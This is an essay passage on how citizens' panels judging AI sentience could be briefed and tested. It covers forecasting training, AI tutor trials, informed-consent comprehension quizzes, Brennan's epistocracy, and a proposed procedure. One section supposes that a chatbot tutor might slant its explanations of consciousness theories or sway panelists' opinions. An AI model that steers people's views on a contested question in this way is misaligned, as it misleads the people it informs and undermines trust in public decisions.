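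The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a 70% chance that an election will be held by June, and it is, her score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it isn't, her score is 0.7², or 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

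Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a credence that a chatbot is sentient, because nobody can find out whether it is. So nobody can show directly that training makes such credences more accurate. Some of what the training teaches should still carry over to judgments about sentience, but probably not all of it.

The skill of checking that credences are consistent should carry over from problems with known answers to theories of consciousness. If a panelist gives 40% credence to each of three theories, and at most one can be right, her credences add up to 120%, which is a mistake whatever the truth about consciousness. A trainer can point this out, and she can fix it. Combining credences across theories, or revising them when an experiment counts against one theory, also works the same way in both kinds of problem.

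The forecasting method of starting from how often similar things have happened is much harder to apply to machine sentience. A forecaster who wants to know whether a government will fall this year can count how often such governments have fallen before, but there is no agreed list of sentient and non-sentient machines to count. A panelist who starts with a credence close to zero because no machine so far has been sentient is assuming an answer to part of the question. She could start with animals instead, many of which are sentient, but all of them are alive. Theories differ on whether being alive matters, and if it does, animals are a poor guide to machines.

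Forecasters can find out whether they are overconfident by practicing with feedback, but panelists can get that feedback only on questions other than sentience. They could predict the results of experiments that are about to finish and about which theories of consciousness disagree. This would be useful because predicting well requires knowing what each theory implies. But a panelist could become very good at it and still have a poor credence about sentience. Two members might handle every practice problem perfectly and still end up with credences of 1% and 60% because they began with different credences in the theories. More training in probability wouldn't show which of them was closer to the truth.

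### Who falls behind, and who forgets?

In Pittsburgh, education had the strongest link with quiz scores. According to Muhlberger and Weber's model, people at the top of their education scale would score about 24 points higher than otherwise similar people at the bottom. The 42 participants with both low incomes and little education averaged 44%, well above what they would have got by guessing but far below the overall average of 73%.

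In an experiment by Esterling and colleagues, people who already knew a lot about politics gained no more from the sessions than people who knew little. That looks more hopeful, but if everyone gains the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. A panelist whose score rises from 30% to 50% has learned as much as one who goes from 60% to 80%, but she may still not know enough to base her vote on what the experts said.

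Schooling may matter because educated people knew more to begin with, read faster or were better at taking tests. Muhlberger and Weber couldn't separate these explanations because they gave no quiz beforehand. People who said they took responsibility for their own political views also scored higher in Pittsburgh, and students who enjoyed thinking hard scored higher on nanotechnology. Organizers can't change who went to university, but they can give slower readers more time and avoid making the material needlessly dull.

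If a jury lasts five weeks, panelists also have to remember a theory explained on the first weekend until they vote. The polls in Brussels and Kaposvár suggest that people can remember simple facts for months or even a year. Theories of consciousness may be easier to mix up than facts about unemployment benefits. A panelist might remember a year later that one theory involved broadcasting and another involved self-monitoring, but not which was which. Organizers could reduce this risk by returning to the theories each weekend instead of covering them all on the first.

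### Could an AI tutor help?

An AI tutor could answer a panelist's questions at any hour and explain the same theory in ten different ways. Three randomized trials published in 2026 give a mixed picture of whether such tutors help students:

| Trial | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2026), *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of using the company's own tutor in lessons led by teachers raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most. |
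| Oreopoulos and Low (2026), *One Click Away* | In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, an online learning program with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those without one. Students seldom used the tutor. |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, comparing sections of the same course. |

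The best result came from lessons where teachers directed students' use of the tutor. That suggests panelists should use a tutor in supervised sessions rather than at home, but the trials differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess. None of them involved adults learning about an unfamiliar dispute over a few weekends. If stronger students gain most, a tutor could widen the gap between the best- and worst-informed members of a panel.

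Meta's forum on AI glasses came closer to what a panel might do. Before the event, 57% of participants used a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials. The Lab published quiz scores only for the participants as a whole, so the scores don't show whether those who used the chatbot learned more. Even if they did, it might be because keener people chose to use it.

A chatbot on a sentience panel would also be teaching people about itself, or at least about systems like it. Companies appear to train their models to deny being conscious, so a panelist who asked about biological naturalism might get an unusually favorable explanation of it. A model trained to claim consciousness could be just as misleading. Restricting the chatbot to the briefing materials would help control what it says, but not the impression it makes. After ten hours of patient, friendly explanations,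 a panelist might find it hard to believe that the chatbot wasn't conscious. She would then be judging it by how well it talks, which is one of the mistakes the briefing is supposed to correct.

Panelists might also suspect the software of taking sides. At Meta's forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. They may have been right, or they may have misread its reminders to consider other arguments. Either way, people would find it harder to trust a verdict on whether such systems deserve protection.

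Organizers who wanted to use an AI tutor could have supporters of the rival theories check a sample of its answers, and program it never to talk about itself. They could also run two panels with the same materials, one with an AI tutor and one with human tutors. If the groups were similar and learned equally well but reached different average credences about sentience, the AI tutor might be the reason. With 40 people on each panel, though, organizers could distinguish only a fairly large difference from chance. Until someone has tried this, human tutors seem the safer choice.

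### How much could a panel learn?

Members of a sentience panel could very probably learn to recall the main claims of four theories. People have learned many unfamiliar facts in a day or less, and a panel would have several days. Members with little education are the most likely to struggle, and some of them could fail to learn the claims even if the panel's average score were 75% or 80%.

Most members could probably learn to tell the theories apart if the briefing concentrated on the differences and returned to them several times. This is mostly an inference, because the quizzes in these studies hardly tested it. Participants in Meta's forum learned definitions best, and telling four theories apart requires more than definitions but less than a full account of how each one works.

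Most members probably couldn't apply the theories to a new AI system without help. Physics students often can't apply Newton's laws after months of lessons, and participants in Meta's forum learned little about how AI works. But good teaching made a large difference in physics, and a panel would need to apply only a few ideas to a few kinds of system. With practice on cases like the warehouse robot, a substantial minority might manage it, and perhaps a majority if the teaching was excellent.

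Many members could learn to combine credences and revise them with new evidence in an hour or two of training, if they used natural frequencies and a calculator. Some would still make mistakes, and trainers would have to watch for people who mistook imaginary possibilities for real machines. Nobody can know whether training would bring members' credences about sentience closer to the truth until there is a way to check whether a machine is sentient.

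## How could understanding be checked before a verdict is relied on?

Some members of a sentience panel would probably still be confused about the theories on the day of the vote, and a government that received the verdict would want to know how many. Organizers could find out with a test. They could then publish the scores beside the verdict, or brief members again and retest them. They could also restrict voting to members who reach a pass mark, or give more votes to members with higher scores.

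Suppose a panel of 150 people votes on whether the law should protect a certain kind of AI. Ninety members pass the test, and 63 of them (70%) favor protection. Of the 60 who fail, 27 (45%) favor it. In total, 90 of the 150 members (60%) favor protection.

| Use of the scores | What the organizers do | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Count all votes equally and report the scores beside the verdict | 60% |
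| Briefing again | Delay the vote until low scorers have had more help and another test | Unknown until they vote |
| Pass mark | Count only the votes of the 90 who passed | 70% |
| Weighting | Give two votes to each member who passed and one to each who failed | 64% |

The choice could decide the outcome. If the panel needed a two-thirds majority to recommend protection, a pass mark would produce a recommendation, but equal votes or these weights would not.

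Publishing the scores is the mildest use. They could go in a "democratic system card", a document that Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Democratic AI is Possible* for describing how well a public decision process works. They warn that making a panel's decisions binding can be risky if its members are uninformed, but the card's main questions about information cover only what went into the decision and who supplied it. Test scores would add whether the members understood it. Readers would not learn that 60 members had failed until after those members had voted, so publishing works best together with a second briefing.

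### Pass marks in medical research

People must give informed consent to join a clinical trial, and some researchers let them sign the form only if they pass a test on what the trial involves. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* and estimated that only about three quarters of participants understood basic points such as the nature of the study and their freedom to withdraw.

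*Protection of Subjects and Informed Consent*, a chapter of the EU's rules on clinical trials, requires researchers to verify that participants have understood the information, but sets no pass mark. Researchers have set different ones. In *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, people in Kenya had two attempts to get at least eight out of ten. *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India* reports a pass mark of 80% but treats six out of eight, which is 75%, as meeting it. *HOME protocol for a national online survey of people who inject drugs* requires four correct answers out of four, partly to find people who need help from staff to take the survey.

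*Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) describes the use of a pass mark in a large trial of a drug to prevent tuberculosis, which recruited adults with HIV in Botswana between 2004 and 2006. To join, each person had to get at least 16 of 20 true/false questions right. Those who failed discussed the trial with a nurse and retook the quiz, and those who failed twice could not join.

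The pass mark excluded very few people. About 4,000 agreed to screening, and only 25 were ineligible for failing the quiz twice. Of the 1,835 participants whose quizzes Chaisson and colleagues analyzed, 80% had passed on the first attempt and nearly all the others on the second.

Some people who passed may have been lucky. Suppose someone knows 12 of the 20 answers and guesses the other eight, with an even chance of getting each one right. She needs at least four correct guesses to pass, which has a probability of about 64%. With two attempts and no learning in between, her chance of passing at least once rises to about 87%. In Botswana, people who had needed a second attempt were more likely than others to fail later quizzes. When the researchers retested participants about six months to two years after they joined, only 63% reached the pass mark.

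People can also get a high total score without understanding something important. More than 90% of the Botswana participants knew what the trial was for, but only about 65% knew that they would not be told whether they were taking a placebo, a pill with no active drug. Guessing would have produced 50%. Someone could get both questions about placebos wrong and still pass with two mistakes to spare. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people got about 90% of the 11 factual questions right, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A person who missed only that question would score 11 out of 12. A sentience panel would therefore need separate standards for recall and application.

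The Botswana quiz also had a faulty answer key. One true statement, that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, was mistranslated into Setswana, the main local language, to say that the medicine would help protect the liver. The researchers discovered this only when they analyzed the results. Under the original key, people got credit for believing something false about a risk to their own health, and more than half of those who took the first quiz in Setswana gave that answer. A similar mistake on a sentience panel could take votes away from the members who had understood the briefing best.

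Low scores can result from a poor briefing. In an Ethiopian trial, *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, 78% of people who went through the usual consent process scored 50% or less on a comprehension test. When researchers adapted the process to local needs, only 9% scored that low. Using the test to exclude people would have removed most of the first group, although many of them could probably have understood a better explanation. But a new format isn't enough by itself. In the randomized trial reported in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, adding any of three kinds of video to the written information made no detectable difference.

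These tests are good evidence that organizers can check understanding quickly and on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that a citizens' panel should have a pass mark. A consent test protects people from risks they haven't understood, and a trial can usually replace anyone who fails. A panelist who failed would lose her say in a public decision, and the panel would resemble the population less closely.

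### The case for excluding the uninformed

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that people have a right not to be governed by the incompetent. He imagines jurors who ignore a trial and convict the defendant anyway. Even if she is guilty, he says, punishing her would be unjust because the jurors took no care over the decision. His "competence principle" extends this to any decision that seriously affects people's lives and that they will be forced to obey. Competent people must make such decisions, and must make them competently. He concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they can vote, for example by passing an exam.

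Brennan (2016) calls a system that gives more voting power to knowledgeable people an "epistocracy". Some versions exclude nobody, such as one that gives everyone a vote and gives extra votes to people who pass a test. In an interview with Illing (2018), Brennan said that restricting the vote to people who pass a test was "probably the worst way" to do epistocracy.

His argument seems to fit a citizens' panel better than an election, because a panel is much more like a jury. But the competence principle applies to decisions that people have to obey. It gives a much weaker reason to exclude anyone from a panel whose advice a parliament can reject than from one whose verdict automatically becomes law.

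Panels already do some of what Brennan wants. Lopez Guerra (2021) describes an "enfranchisement lottery", in which only a random sample of citizens could vote in an election, and only after taking part in a process designed to make them competent. A panel that requires its members to attend every briefing comes close to this, but it keeps out only people who ignore the evidence, not those who listen carefully and remain confused. According to *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022), Brennan also objects in his later work to jurors who try hard but find the case too complicated, so an attendance rule probably wouldn't satisfy him.

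### Who would lose their votes?

A pass mark would probably exclude people with little education more often than others. In Botswana, 73% of participants with no formal education passed at the first attempt, compared with 89% of those who had gone beyond secondary school. Part of the difference may come from the tests. *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials* (Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues, 2012) points out that true/false and multiple-choice questions can be hard for people who have little education or have rarely taken tests.

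Suppose half of a 40-person panel have university degrees, and only members who pass a quiz can vote. If 18 of the 20 graduates pass but only 10 of the other 20 do, graduates will cast 64% of the votes. Organizers draw a panel by lottery so that it resembles the public, and the quiz would undo much of that resemblance.

Brennan replies that if past oppression keeps members of some groups out of medical school, the injustice is the disadvantage it left them with, and a law requiring surgeons to have medical degrees is not itself unjust. The argument works well for surgeons because patients need only their skill. A panel is also supposed to bring together people with different experiences and values, and it does that less well if the people who struggled at school have no vote.

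Some members would lose their votes through bad luck. Suppose a panelist could answer 80% of the questions the test writers might have chosen. On a set of 20, she would still have about a 37% chance of scoring below a cutoff of 16. Weighting votes by score avoids a single cutoff, but luck would still give some members slightly more voting power than others.

Brennan's preferred system is meant to avoid these problems. Everyone votes, takes a quiz and gives some personal details, and statisticians then estimate what the same population would have wanted if it had been well informed. Kogelmann describes another version, in which people who pass also vote on behalf of members of their demographic group who fail. On a panel, these groups would be tiny. If only two of ten members without a high school diploma passed, those two would cast all ten votes.

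### Who would write the test?

Brennan accepts that political parties and interest groups would try to control a voting exam. AI companies and campaigners for AI rights would be tempted to do the same with a test of what panel members understand about sentience, and whoever wrote it could favor one side even if every question were accurate. For example, if most of the test were about computational functionalism, members who had decided that only living things can feel might have paid less attention to that theory, so more of them would fail.

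Even an honest exam writer has to decide what a voter needs to know. Brennan discusses an objection drawn from the philosopher David Estlund's work: a voter might reasonably think one candidate is so bad on civil liberties that economics doesn't matter in that election, but an exam could still disqualify that voter for knowing no economics. Similarly, a panelist might oppose a moratorium because she thinks no government could enforce it. Her reason doesn't depend on integrated information theory, so it would be odd to take away her vote for misunderstanding it.

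Brennan has suggested using an existing exam, such as the American citizenship test, but there is no widely accepted equivalent for consciousness. He also told Illing that about 500 randomly chosen citizens could be paid to deliberate and decide what goes on the test. He thinks people know what a good voter should know, even if they don't know those things themselves. Ordinary citizens could sensibly decide which topics matter to a sentience panel, but they would need specialists to check the answers.

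A test would also miss panelists' motives. Kogelmann argues that competent voters need to be motivated to do what is right, and that no exam can detect this because people would lie. A panelist who owned shares in an AI company might get full marks and still vote to protect her investment.

### What a gap between high and low scorers shows

In the panel of 150, 70% of those who passed favored protection, compared with 45% of those who failed. This difference does not by itself show that people who understand the subject favor protection, or that the members who failed would have favored it if they had understood the subject.

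Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, explain the flaw in this kind of inference. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Similarly, knowledge might make each person vote better, but the people who acquire it might also have biases that make them vote worse. The objection does not establish which group votes better.

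Something similar could explain the whole gap on the panel. Suppose 100 members arrived already worried that AI might suffer. They found the briefing interesting, and 75 of them passed. Only 15 of the other 50 did. The votes might then look like this:

| Members who | Passed and favor protection | Failed and favor protection |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived worried about AI suffering | 60 of 75 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
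| Did not arrive worried | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| All members | 63 of 90 (70%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

Among members who started with the same attitude, those who passed voted exactly like those who failed. The gap appears only because worried members were more likely to pass. A pass mark would raise support from 60% to 70% by removing more of the members who hadn't been worried. A statistician who assumed that knowledge caused the gap would estimate that a fully informed panel would be 70% in favor, when in this example it would be 60%.

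Organizers can check for this if they record members' opinions before the briefing. If the gap remains among people who started with similar opinions and education, understanding becomes a more plausible explanation, though other differences could still be the cause. Even then, the gap wouldn't show that protection was the right policy.

The comparison shows that the majority didn't depend on people who failed, since most of those who passed also favored protection. Suppose instead that 40 of the 90 who passed and 45 of the 60 who failed were in favor. The overall vote would be 57% in favor, but most members who passed would be against. A government should hesitate before relying on that verdict, and the organizers should find out whether the low scorers had misunderstood something that affected their votes.

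### How well would another panel do?

If 105 of the 150 members answer a question correctly, then 70% of this panel did so, and there is no margin of error on that figure. (Some of them may have guessed.) A margin is needed if a government treats the members as a sample, to predict how fresh panels would do on average after the same briefing. If a share *p* of *n* members answer correctly, the usual 95% margin is:

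1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7, this is about 7 percentage points for a panel of 150 members and 20 for one of 21, the size of the embryo-editing jury. A result from the larger panel would suggest that the average for fresh panels is between about 63% and 77%, while the same result from the smaller one would suggest a range of about 50% to 90%.

The result for any single new panel is harder to predict, because its members might be unusually quick or slow. If it were the same size as the first, the margins would be about 10 and 28 points. All these figures assume members answer independently. If one confident person misleads a discussion group of ten, all ten may make the same mistake, and the true margins will be wider.

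The margin of error is even wider when comparing high and low scorers. The 25-point gap on the panel of 150 has a margin of about 16 points, so chance in who was selected is unlikely to explain all of it. On a panel of 21 with similar percentages, the margin would be more than 40 points, and a government could learn almost nothing from the gap about people outside the panel.

### A proposed procedure

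The procedure below is a proposal. Most of its parts have precedents in deliberative polls or medical research, but nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a citizens' panel. It combines publishing the scores with a second briefing, and every member keeps an equal vote. The numbers are only examples.

1. **Fix the rules.** Before drawing the panel, the organizers announce what it will decide and how much understanding that requires. They might say that they will hold a second briefing if fewer than 80% of members can tell the main theories apart. If the score is still below 80% after a retest, the panel will weigh precautions but will not judge how likely the AI is to be sentient.
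2. **Appoint independent test writers.** They have no part in the briefing and no stake in the verdict. A small group of randomly chosen citizens helps them choose the topics, and supporters of the rival theories approve the answer key. The speakers never see the questions.
3. **Test members before the briefing.** They take the first test, and state their opinions, before they receive any reading. A comparison group of similar people does the same.
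4. **Test them again before the vote.** Both groups take a second test about a week before the panel votes. This leaves time to find out which points members have missed and explain them differently, preferably with a new speaker, and then to retest the members on new questions.
5. **Interview a random subset.** People from outside the project interview 30 of the 150 members before the briefing and again before the vote. They ask each member to explain a theory and apply it to a new case. At 15 minutes each, the 60 interviews would take 15 hours.
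6. **Keep the vote private.** Each member uses an anonymous code on the tests and the ballot, so researchers can compare votes by score without knowing who cast them.
7. **Test both groups again six months later.** This comes too late to affect the vote, but it shows whether members could still explain their reasons when a parliament debates the verdict.
8. **Publish the results.** The report gives the scores for each topic, the number of members who dropped out, and the vote among high and low scorers. A very small panel should leave out any breakdown that would reveal how one person scored or voted.

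The vaccine trial protocol *Study protocol for a phase 1/2, single-centre, double-blind, double-dummy, randomized, active-controlled* requires a staff member other than the one who explains the study to be present at the test of understanding. This is a sensible precaution for a panel too, because people who give a briefing may be inclined to think it worked.

Members should also have a chance to correct their mistakes. In *Using provocative design to foster electronic informed consent innovation*, participants generally welcomed a test of understanding but disliked a version that gave them only one attempt to get everything right. They also wanted advance notice of the test and an explanation of its purpose.

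The questions should rotate, so that nobody sees the same one twice. But if the second set is easier than the first, scores will rise even if nobody has learned anything. The organizers can correct for this by giving half the members set A first and set B second, and the other half the reverse. Suppose the true gain is 20 points and set B is 10 points easier. Members who take A and then B will appear to gain 30 points, and those who take B and then A only 10. The average is the true gain of 20. With a third test, the organizers would need three sets and three groups.

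### Teaching to the test

Once people know that a score will matter, they have a reason to raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure. A pass mark would put the most pressure on members, who might memorize facts about the theories and neglect the arguments over policy, which are harder to test. If organizers published the scores without setting a pass mark, the pressure would fall mainly on the organizers and their speakers, who would want the briefing to look successful.

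Brennan expects that companies would offer courses for a voting exam, as they do for college entrance tests, and he seems to welcome this. Such courses would be good if they taught people what they needed to know. Speakers on a sentience panel could usefully prepare members for a test question about a new kind of chatbot by spending an afternoon applying the theories to a robot, a thermostat and a crab. It would not be useful to drill members to choose any answer that contained the word "broadcasts".

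It can be hard to distinguish these using scores alone. In Botswana, the share of participants who passed rose from 63% on the second quiz to 72% on the third and 76% on the fourth. Chaisson and colleagues think that repeating the quiz may have reinforced what people knew, but also note that those who understood the trial may have been more likely to stay in it. The quiz had the same 20 questions every time, so some participants may have learned the answers. Interviews would help a panel's organizers tell the difference. If quiz scores rose sharply but members could explain no more than before, the organizers should suspect that the briefing had mainly taught members how to answer the quiz.

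### Should experts and legislators take the test too?

Testing a bus driver on theories of consciousness may seem unfair when the legislators who will act on her verdict don't have to know any. Brennan's competence principle applies to politicians, judges and police officers as well as voters, so he would have little reason to object to testing them all.

There is reason to expect more of panelists than of legislators, because a large part of a panel's claim to be heard is that its members have studied the question. Legislators can claim authority because voters elected them and can remove them, but nobody elected the panel. If its members haven't understood the question, an ordinary opinion poll would be cheaper and would represent the public better.

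Legislators' scores would be useful for comparison. For example, a panel average of 65% may look poor unless readers know that the committee considering its advice averaged 45%. Legislators could take the test anonymously, and the organizers could publish only the average. A compulsory exam with a pass mark would be much more dangerous, because whoever wrote it could influence who was allowed to make laws.

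Experts need a different check, because a specialist in global workspace theory would find the panel's questions about it easy but might describe integrated information theory badly. Before the briefing, each speaker could write a short explanation of a rival theory, and supporters of that theory could say whether they recognized their view in it. Speakers could also answer the question about combining credences, since knowing a lot about brains doesn't guarantee skill with probabilities. If a speaker did badly, the organizers could correct the briefing before the panel heard it.
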